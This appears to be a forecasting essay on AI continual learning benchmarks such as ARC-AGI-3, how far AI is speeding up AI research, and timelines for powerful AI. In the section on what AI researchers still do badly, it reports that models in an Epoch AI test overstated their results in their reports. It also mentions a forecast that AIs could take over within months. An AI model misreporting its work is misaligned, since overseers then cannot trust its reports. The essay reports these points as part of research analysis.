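The best-known test of learning within a task is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. In each game, the agent sees a grid of coloured squares and the actions it may take, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and plan how to win.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. The test therefore measures how much experience an agent needs, which most benchmarks do not measure.

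When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The next models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). Claude Opus 4.8 then reached 1.5% (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*), and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, 2026, *Claude Opus 5*). In November, Mowshowitz reported 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

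All these scores are for the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The table shows the records.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score divided by distance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.08 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
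| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 3.8 |

Going from 0.5% to 1.5% triples the score, though the gain is far smaller in percentage points than going from 30% to 63%. Near the top of the scale, the remaining failures matter more. The last column accounts for both, much as the S-curve behind the ECI does. In that column, each record was between two and six times the one before, so the rise came in several big steps.

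The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored around 20%. If that includes Fable 5, which came out on 9 June, twelve days after Opus 4.8, the biggest step was between those two models. Part of that step was probably due to release timing, as with the gain in general capability between them. If the score doesn't include Fable 5, the fastest gain seems to have come in the 15 days in July between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

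ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of leading models. That fairly describes its result on this test, but Astra's first ECI score was within about a point of the existing trend, so this was another jump on a narrow test.

### How much did the setup matter?

In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older text. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

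In ARC Prize's later tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its notes and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning. With both, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting for how long it reasons. It also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. So by late 2026 the best AI could learn these games from less experience than a typical person.

Scaffolds made an even bigger difference. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything they had seen, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95% on the public games without any change to its weights. The comparison somewhat favors the scaffold, because Zeng and colleagues reran games that went badly and kept the better score. They could also look at the public games while designing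 the scaffold. But those advantages seem unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

This looks like the overhang that Herd described. GPT-5.6 Sol could already reason well enough to solve most of the games, but it failed because its scaffold made poor use of that reasoning. On this test, a better way to keep and check ideas raised performance almost at once. However, people designed the scaffold, and an agent that found such improvements by itself would be learning in a much stronger sense.

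The same approach works with a smaller open model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open Qwen model that ran on a single graphics card. The agent recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that it could read after its context filled up, and it scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, which is evidence that no single trick produced it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winning team scored 72.56%.

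### Did developers train for the test?

The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's lead, though nobody has confirmed it. ARC Prize keeps the games behind its main scores private, so developers can't train on those exact games, but they could still make thousands of similar ones to train on.

Skill at related puzzles isn't enough to do well on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Inkling 2 Small, a November model, scored 82% on ARC-AGI-2, where the puzzles don't respond to the player, but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Models that do well on ARC-AGI-3 may have had more practice at exploring, either for this test or for agent work in general.

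Training for the test can't explain the rise in GPT-5.6 Sol's score, since its weights stayed the same. It could explain some of the differences between models. Unlike most work, the games also have fixed rules and definite endings, so an agent can find out whether its theory is right, which is often impossible in an office or a laboratory.

The test measures each game separately, so what an agent learns in one game doesn't help it in the next. Someone who used GPT-6 Astra for a year could expect it to pick up each new task quickly, but these scores are no evidence that it would be better at the job in December than in January.

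### Measuring learning across tasks

To measure that kind of learning, researchers need a series of problems in which solving earlier ones helps with later ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes six such series, each with 12 to 120 problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels. For example, some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers this needs fewer searches to answer later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

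A strong model might do well on every question without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a fresh start for every problem. They measure the share of the possible improvement that memory provides:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with memory} - \text{score without memory}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without memory}}$$

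With memory, the best system gained about 25% of the points it had missed without it. For example, an agent that scored 40 out of 100 without memory would score 55 with it, gaining 15 of a possible 60 points.

| How the agent remembers | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
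| Searches saved memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Keeps everything in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Keeps everything in its context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
| Keeps everything in its context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $8 |
| Updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |
| Keeps everything in its context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15 |

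The simplest method did best, and the most expensive memory system was among the worst. With the same GPT-5.4 model, the gain ranged from 8% to 20% depending on how the agent remembered. Stronger models didn't reliably learn more. Gemini 3 Flash gained more than twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is larger and more expensive. This suggests that learning across tasks is partly separate from general capability, so we may learn little about it from progress on the ECI.

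Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. They also had trouble when conditions changed. Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first problem after each change, where an agent can rely only on older lessons. GPT-5.4 with everything in its context barely improved on those problems. Most of its improvement came from adapting to the current conditions, and it lost much of that improvement when the conditions changed.

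Even with the winning method, the agent carries lessons from one problem to the next only because the whole series fits in one long session. If the session closed, the agent would have to start again, so the method doesn't produce lasting learning in the full sense.

These results are also getting old. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still lists the same 12 systems, all with models from early 2026 or before, and the best gain listed is now 24.1%. It has no scores for the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3, so we can't tell from it whether lasting learning improved along with learning within a game.

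Newer tests use longer or more controlled series of tasks. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, tests whether agents can combine lessons from earlier tasks. It covers coding, research and language reasoning, and its designers control the order of the tasks, so they can make later ones depend on earlier ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can add to or revise its saved skills. The researchers then compare its results with those of an agent that does every task separately.

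*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) imitates office work, with documents and software that keep their state between tasks. Agents must pass each level before they can try the next, so an agent that doesn't build on its experience may get stuck. The paper concluded in October that continual learning was still a key challenge for current agents.

### At once or by degrees?

So far, AI agents are gaining the ability to learn from their own work gradually, although some of the steps are large. People already use poor versions of continual learning, such as saved notes, reusable skills and frequent retraining, much as Patel expected.

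The evidence is strongest for learning within a task, where the best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 79% in less than eight months, with at least five new records along the way. Anyone following the test had only a little warning, because a company that saw the 7.8% record in July and planned for slow progress would have been badly wrong by September.

There isn't yet a good series of scores over time for learning across tasks, but one comparison suggests that better models make memory more useful. *Claude Fable 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement of that model, reports that the same memory raised Fable 5's score three times as much as Opus 4.8's. This supports Herd's claim that the abilities are complementary. It also means that existing memory systems could become more valuable with each new model, even if nobody improves them.

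A jump is still possible. The GPT-5.6 Sol results show how much a frozen model can gain from a better scaffold, and existing models might have similar untapped gains from lasting learning. Memory systems may be failing for a fairly simple reason, in which case one good method could greatly improve many agents within months. But companies can sell improved memory while it is still weak, as they did with lasers, so a long wait followed by one huge leap is less likely than it would be for a method that needed a new kind of AI.

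### Can today's models become true continual learners?

Byrnes thinks imitating people can't teach a model how to keep learning. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a scientist who spends a year on a new subject. Her writing in December depends on a year of changes in her brain. To predict it from what she knew in January, a model whose weights no longer change would have to work out the results of all that learning. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a good learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps. A system that did this would be learning through that algorithm rather than by imitation.

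If a model had been trained only on very old books, a developer who wanted it to contribute to modern physics could put a library of recent textbooks in its context or train it on them. Training would probably work much better, because many ideas in physics depend on other ideas, and models struggle to use many connected new ideas from their context alone.

ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against a strong version of this view. Frozen models worked out the rules of games they had never seen, and did so more efficiently than most people. However, a year of scientific work might take much more space to write down than the rules of a game. Byrnes's argument also applies less clearly to a model like Composer, whose weights change. For such models, the disagreement is about whether further training can give them new ideas or mostly new habits.

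Nathan Lambert, who researches how to train open language models, sees continual learning as more a systems design problem than a learning problem. People adapt to a job because they absorb a lot of information about it, while models usually get very little. On this view, longer contexts and scaffolds that supply the right information could give users most of what they want from continual learning, even if the model never learns as a person does.

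The recent tests support Lambert. Keeping more of a model's reasoning greatly improved its play on ARC-AGI-3, and keeping everything in the context beat most special memory systems on Continual Learning Bench. But this approach becomes harder as experience accumulates. Suppose an agent reads and writes 100,000 tokens an hour. A one-million-token context would hold ten hours of its work, but a 2,000-hour working year would involve 200 million tokens. To fit the year's work in the context, the scaffold would have to leave out 99.5% of the text without losing the lessons.

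Some kinds of knowledge might be easy to write down. Someone who works in an office for a year may learn which customers pay late, how the manager likes reports written, and why nobody touches the old billing program, all of which would fit in a few pages. Skills like judging whether an experiment is worth running are much harder to write down, and people who have them often can't explain how they make such judgments.

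This leads to a view between Byrnes's and Lambert's, that continual learning in language models will be useful but shallow. Agents would learn facts, preferences and procedures, and become much better at particular jobs, but would rarely develop new concepts or much better judgement. Their economic value could rise quickly while their general ability stayed close to the existing trend.

Results from Continual Learning Bench fit this view fairly well. The best system learned to forecast furniture sales and to map which radio channels were in use. It gained little at poker, where it had to work out an opponent's strategy, or in medical studies full of misleading correlations. In the sales series, it improved by the third problem and then levelled off. These results cover one early-2026 model on short series, so they can't rule out deeper learning in newer agents. An agent that was still improving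 after a hundred related jobs would be stronger evidence, especially if it also got better at jobs its notes didn't cover.

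## Could AI doing AI research turn gradual gains into a jump?

An agent that can run a long project and learn from experiments can do AI research, including how to build better agents. Those agents can then do the next round of research. Some people expect this loop to turn steady gains in agency and learning into sudden growth in capability. The loop could work even if no agent learns on the job as a person does, because developers can build each discovery into the next model.

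CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a wide split among observers. Some think the growing use of AI inside AI companies means that fully automated research is coming, perhaps with progress too fast for people to understand or control. Others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

### When the loop runs away

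Suppose that AI does all the research and runs on a fixed number of chips. If it finds algorithms that are twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But the easy ideas go first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. A simple way to express this is

$$S = R^{\,r}$$

where *R* is all the research done so far, *S* is the efficiency of the software, and *r* is the return to research. If *r* is 1, each doubling of *R* doubles efficiency, which doubles the speed of research, and the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last one. Growth runs away only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of research more than doubles efficiency.

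Limited computing power makes this condition much harder to meet. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and having more ideas doesn't produce more chips. If the pace of research depends equally on labour (*L*) and on computing power for experiments (*K*), then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

With *K* fixed, doubling AI labour speeds up research by only 41%. For growth to run away, each doubling of research must now more than quadruple efficiency, so *r* must be above 2. The table shows how many months each doubling of research would take if *r* were 1.5 and the first doubling took a year.

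| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour matters | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Labour and a fixed supply of chips matter equally | 12 | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 |

In the first row, growth would become infinite after about 41 months if nothing else limited it. In the second, AI still improves AI, but progress slows down.

Real companies probably fall between the two rows. They keep buying chips, and better algorithms let some experiments use less compute. However, some ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers still need to run some large experiments.

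### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a big gain in researchers' output may speed up AI progress only modestly. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and that progress in algorithms depends on experiments as well as labour.

Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithms improve twice as fast, because the square root of 4 is 2. If algorithms had been responsible for half of all progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace becomes

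$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5$$

times what it was. To double the overall pace, Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast. After widening this range to between 2 and 3 for uncertainty, she squares it to get the gain in labour, which is four- to ninefold. A tenfold gain in this sense means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, including thinking and reading. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would get in one another's way.

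Keeping up the faster pace takes still more, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Suppose a company's staff and its computing power for experiments each double every year, which is just enough to keep algorithms improving at the old pace. To keep improving them twice as fast, research input must double twice a year instead of once. Labour counts for only half of that input, so if computing power still doubles once a year, labour must double three times. Hiring provides one of those doublings and AI has to provide the other two, so AI's boost to each researcher must quadruple every year.

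Cotra therefore guesses that a company that has been moving at double speed for several months may already need a boost of about tenfold to keep that pace, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. The argument implies that AI's contribution could be growing fast even while the company's pace stays constant.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

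Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't get to try the unreleased models, but they had the models' scores and the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Using those dates keeps release delays from distorting the trend.

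The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

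METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate *r*. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This finding is important if true, but outsiders can't check it.

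METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

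If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the overall pace to 1.8 times the old one. By Cotra's arithmetic, that takes a five- to sevenfold gain in labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The speed-up would be much larger than most outsiders expected. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Is it just reasoning training, a year late?

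The same data have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, an ongoing discussion thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looks at each company's best models separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since agents then were too weak to help much. Anthropic's may simply be the result of it adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later.

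METR's figures give this some support. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration since October 2025 fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. A late catch-up would also be consistent with the drop. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule that out, because a company can progress faster by using the same computing power differently.

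In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found a similar pattern in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies he charted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it, which can happen even if no company's own growth accelerates.

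The late catch-up probably explains a good part of what happened in late 2025. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole of the following year, because METR had access to the internal evidence and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The strength of this objection depends on how reliable METR's judgement is. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company during the work.

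### What the companies measure

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from its own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. On METR's test tasks, the best agents do about as well on work that would take a person a working week. This difference is the gap between benchmarks and real research that Naam described.

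The 46% also averages over very uneven abilities. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, agents would complete both without help only about 20% of the time.

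With human help, agents are more useful than the unaided figure suggests. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Researchers have also been delegating harder work as agents improve, so a rising success rate may understate progress.

Other figures in the September post measure activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and this figure rose to $2,400 by October. Researchers were each running more experiments than ever, though OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown. The most persuasive detail is that attendance fell sharply at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues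 fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents had taken over much of that work, but they were doing hardly any of the high-level planning.

Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its research. This is a share of the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's success rate, and neither figure measures how much faster the next model will arrive.

### Asking the staff

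Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. In one early result, which wunan started a forum discussion about, heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. Respondents to a later survey, about Mythos Preview, reported a fourfold gain. By October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

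Such answers are poor measurements. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that programmers using AI believed it had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff do, and the tools have improved enormously since, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

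In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what question Anthropic's staff answered in the survey and how long they spent on it. It suggests that if Anthropic didn't consider the survey meaningful, the company should have said so or left it out. Anthropic said at the time that AI had sped up its overall progress by well under a factor of two. Cotra's arithmetic shows that this would be compatible with a fourfold gain in researchers' productivity.

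Cotra notes that the 12-fold figure is surprisingly close to the tenfold boost she calculated. Both numbers are uncertain, which makes the agreement less impressive.

### Eight times as much code

Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, tried to get a firmer estimate from what Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that research needs code and other work in equal measure, and that AI doesn't speed up the other work at all. Research output then rises by

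$$8^{1/2} \times 1^{1/2} \approx 2.8$$

The result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, extra code is worth less, but people would also have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made coding far faster for output to rise eightfold. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a sensible researcher would have produced at most twice as much of it. The eightfold increase is therefore some evidence that the extra code is useful.

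This assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that people spend their time sensibly. Kwa acknowledges that both assumptions are shaky. In METR's experiment, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.8 lowers the estimated gain in research output from 2.8-fold to about 2.1-fold. Kwa argues that wordier code can't explain the recent growth, because code per contributor had already reached 2.5 times the old level by late 2025, when AI was writing most of it, and then more than tripled.

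Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. On those estimates, there would be about 2.7 times as much useful code, and research output would be only 1.6 times as high. Other critics argued that much of the new code went into products such as Claude Code, which may be good for business without speeding up research. They also pointed out that employees have a reason to produce more code when their company publicises the total. One programmer who works with agents said that his team now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

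Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5-fold and said some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. On Cotra's assumptions, even his original estimate of 2.8-fold would raise the overall pace of progress by only about a third to a half, well short of the 80% that METR attributes to AI in October. AI's help may have grown a lot over the summer, especially with work other than coding, or METR's figure may be too high.

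### What AI researchers still do badly

Direct tests suggest that agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

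Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions whose answers nobody had published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had done the original research rejected both of their results.

When Hong tested models on Epoch AI's own work in November, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own work to better work by people. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. These models are recent, so the result is harder to dismiss than the two earlier ones.

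Poor judgement wastes much of the benefit of running many agents at once. Suppose one idea in 20 is good. An agent that tries 100 ideas has a 99% chance of finding at least one good one. But if it can't tell which are good and picks one at random, its chance of picking a good one is still 5%. Experiments can show which ideas are good when there is a clear number to improve, which may be why METR found the speed-up on well-specified tasks and was much less sure about anything broader.

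These are failures of the active checking that Herd thinks understanding requires. They may also be in the part of research that matters most for a jump. If the missing part is a much better method of continual learning, an AI doing research would have to invent a training method that people haven't thought of. Epoch AI's October test comes closest to testing that ability. The models scored poorly, at 15% and 2%, but they were several months behind the best ones even when Epoch AI published the test.

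### A jump, a slope change or neither?

The evidence from Anthropic looks most like a slope change. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models don't fit a single step up at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old pace, although the public models alone could. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9, which makes a lasting change in pace more likely than a one-off rise. For the industry as a whole, the acceleration since October 2025 is smaller, and it is less clear how much of it comes from AI.

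Neither result is evidence that the loop has begun to run away. If it had, the pace would keep rising, to three and then four times the old rate, and a year of noisy scores is too short to show that. A pace that stayed at double the old rate throughout 2027 could still be a sign of a strong loop, if ideas are getting harder to find as fast as Cotra assumes. A fall back toward the old rate would suggest that AI had sped up research until computing power or human judgement limited further gains.

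The public may find out late that AI has sharply sped up AI research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic has a formal threshold for this, which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published that review in November, almost four months later, which at double the old pace is enough time for almost eight months' worth of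 earlier progress.

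## What timing forecasts follow?

The possibility of a jump can move the expected date of powerful AI earlier or later. If existing methods are enough to build it, a jump can only bring the date forward. If they lack an essential ability, progress will stall until somebody finds a way to add it, and powerful AI may come later but more abruptly.

Two people who both expect a jump can therefore disagree by many years about when powerful AI will arrive. Herd thinks language models already have most of what they need and that developers will add the rest fairly easily, which favours early dates. Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent, so the date depends on when somebody finds a different method. He expects superintelligence within two years of that method's first impressive results.

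Patel's dates fall in between. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. He has since moved to earlier dates. According to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

People who expect smooth progress can also forecast early dates. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who made the best-known case for smooth progress, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

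### How long would a missing ability take to find?

Kokotajlo replied to Patel's 2032 date by giving even odds of continual learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become superhuman at coding first, which would speed up research on everything else. An idea that seems likely to arrive in 2032 at today's pace could then arrive within months.

The blogger Scott Alexander also doubts that a missing ability would cause a long delay. AI companies are currently content to improve the methods they have. If those methods stopped improving, he argues, the companies would all search hard for a new one, with far more money and researchers than the field had in the past.

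Alexander's argument is strongest if finding the new method mostly takes effort. If it takes an unusual insight, ten times as many researchers might not find it much sooner. One of Patel's readers thought continual learning could take decades if it needs truly new thinking. But AI companies already have a strong incentive to look for it, and that incentive would grow if their existing methods stalled.

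### A worked example

Suppose a target is 10 doublings of capability away and each doubling takes four months. Steady progress reaches the target in 40 months. Now add a chance of one jump worth four doublings, at a rate of 0.2 a year. The probability that the jump hasn't happened after *t* years is

$$P(\text{no jump yet}) = e^{-0.2t}$$

which is 67% after 24 months and 51% after 40.

There is a 33% chance that the jump comes in the first 24 months. AI then reaches the target at month 24, because six ordinary doublings plus four extra ones make the required ten. There is a 16% chance that the jump comes between months 24 and 40, in which case AI reaches the target on the same day. In the remaining 51% of cases, no jump comes before month 40, when steady progress reaches the target. The median therefore stays at 40 months, while the mean falls to about 33.

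Suppose instead that existing methods stall after six doublings, so that AI can't reach the target without the jump. The chance of arrival at month 24 is still 33%, but arrival at month 40 is no longer guaranteed. The last row of the table adds Alexander's argument by assuming that companies become four times as likely to find the missing part once progress stalls.

| | Median | Mean | Chance that AI reaches the target on the day of the jump | Chance of still waiting after five years |
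|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 40 months | 40 months | 0% | 0% |
| Jump helps | 40 months | 33 months | 16% | 0% |
| Jump is essential | 42 months | 64 months | 67% | 37% |
| Jump is essential, with a harder search after month 24 | 28 months | 34 months | 67% | 6% |

The medians in the second and third rows are almost the same, but a sudden arrival and a long wait are each four times as likely when the jump is essential. A forecast that gives only a median date therefore leaves out most of what people would need to know to prepare.

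Searching harder for a missing ability removes most of the extra delay but makes the jump in capability no less abrupt. So if Alexander is right, a missing ability is still a good reason to expect less warning, but not to expect much more time.

The rate of 0.2 a year is only an illustration. Greenblatt estimates a 10% chance of a two-year advance before AI fully automates AI research, which implies a lower rate unless that automation is very close.

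### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest forecasting method uses only the current time horizon, its doubling time and a target. By November 2026 the best agents could finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take about 5.6 more doublings. At that pace, agents would get there in about 20 months, in mid-2028, or in early 2030 at the older pace of seven months per doubling.

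The target time horizon is harder to choose than the pace of progress toward it. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, tries to predict when AI will reach a level it calls Automated Coder, at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a discussion of its April forecasts, the group said Kokotajlo thought this level would require an 80% time horizon of one year, while his colleague Eli Lifland thought it would require a time horizon of 125 years.

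Those targets, a one-year horizon and a 125-year one, are seven doublings apart, which is 25 months at the current pace. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, agents would cross that gap in about 10 months and would pass every finite horizon within three years. Small differences in early measurements would then lead to very different forecasts.

A straight trend line does not allow for a jump. Forecasters can use a faster recent pace or assume that doubling times shrink, but both adjustments describe smooth growth. They could also add a random jump, as in the worked example, but they can't estimate its probability or size from the trend.

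The measure might also rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, describes her colleague Tom's suggestion to measure a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, the two times are similar, because a team can't speed up a short task much. But a project that would take one person several years might take a team only a few months. If agents can divide work as teams do, their time horizon measured against one person could rise very quickly, because the longest tasks would be little harder for them than tasks of a few weeks.

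### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project launched a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model*, in December 2025. Its forecast for full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the previous model's, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. The model simulates growth in computing power, human labour and AI's own contribution to research. It originally used time horizons to estimate how capable an Automated Coder would have to be.

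In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate this. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the ECI. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI. If the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially, the time left is

$$\text{time left} = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{\text{target}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}\right)$$

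where *u* is uplift and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028.

These inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting from it would push the date to 2030. A doubling time of 3.6 months would bring the date forward to late 2027. That pace comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the two surveys covered different groups of employees and summarised their answers differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

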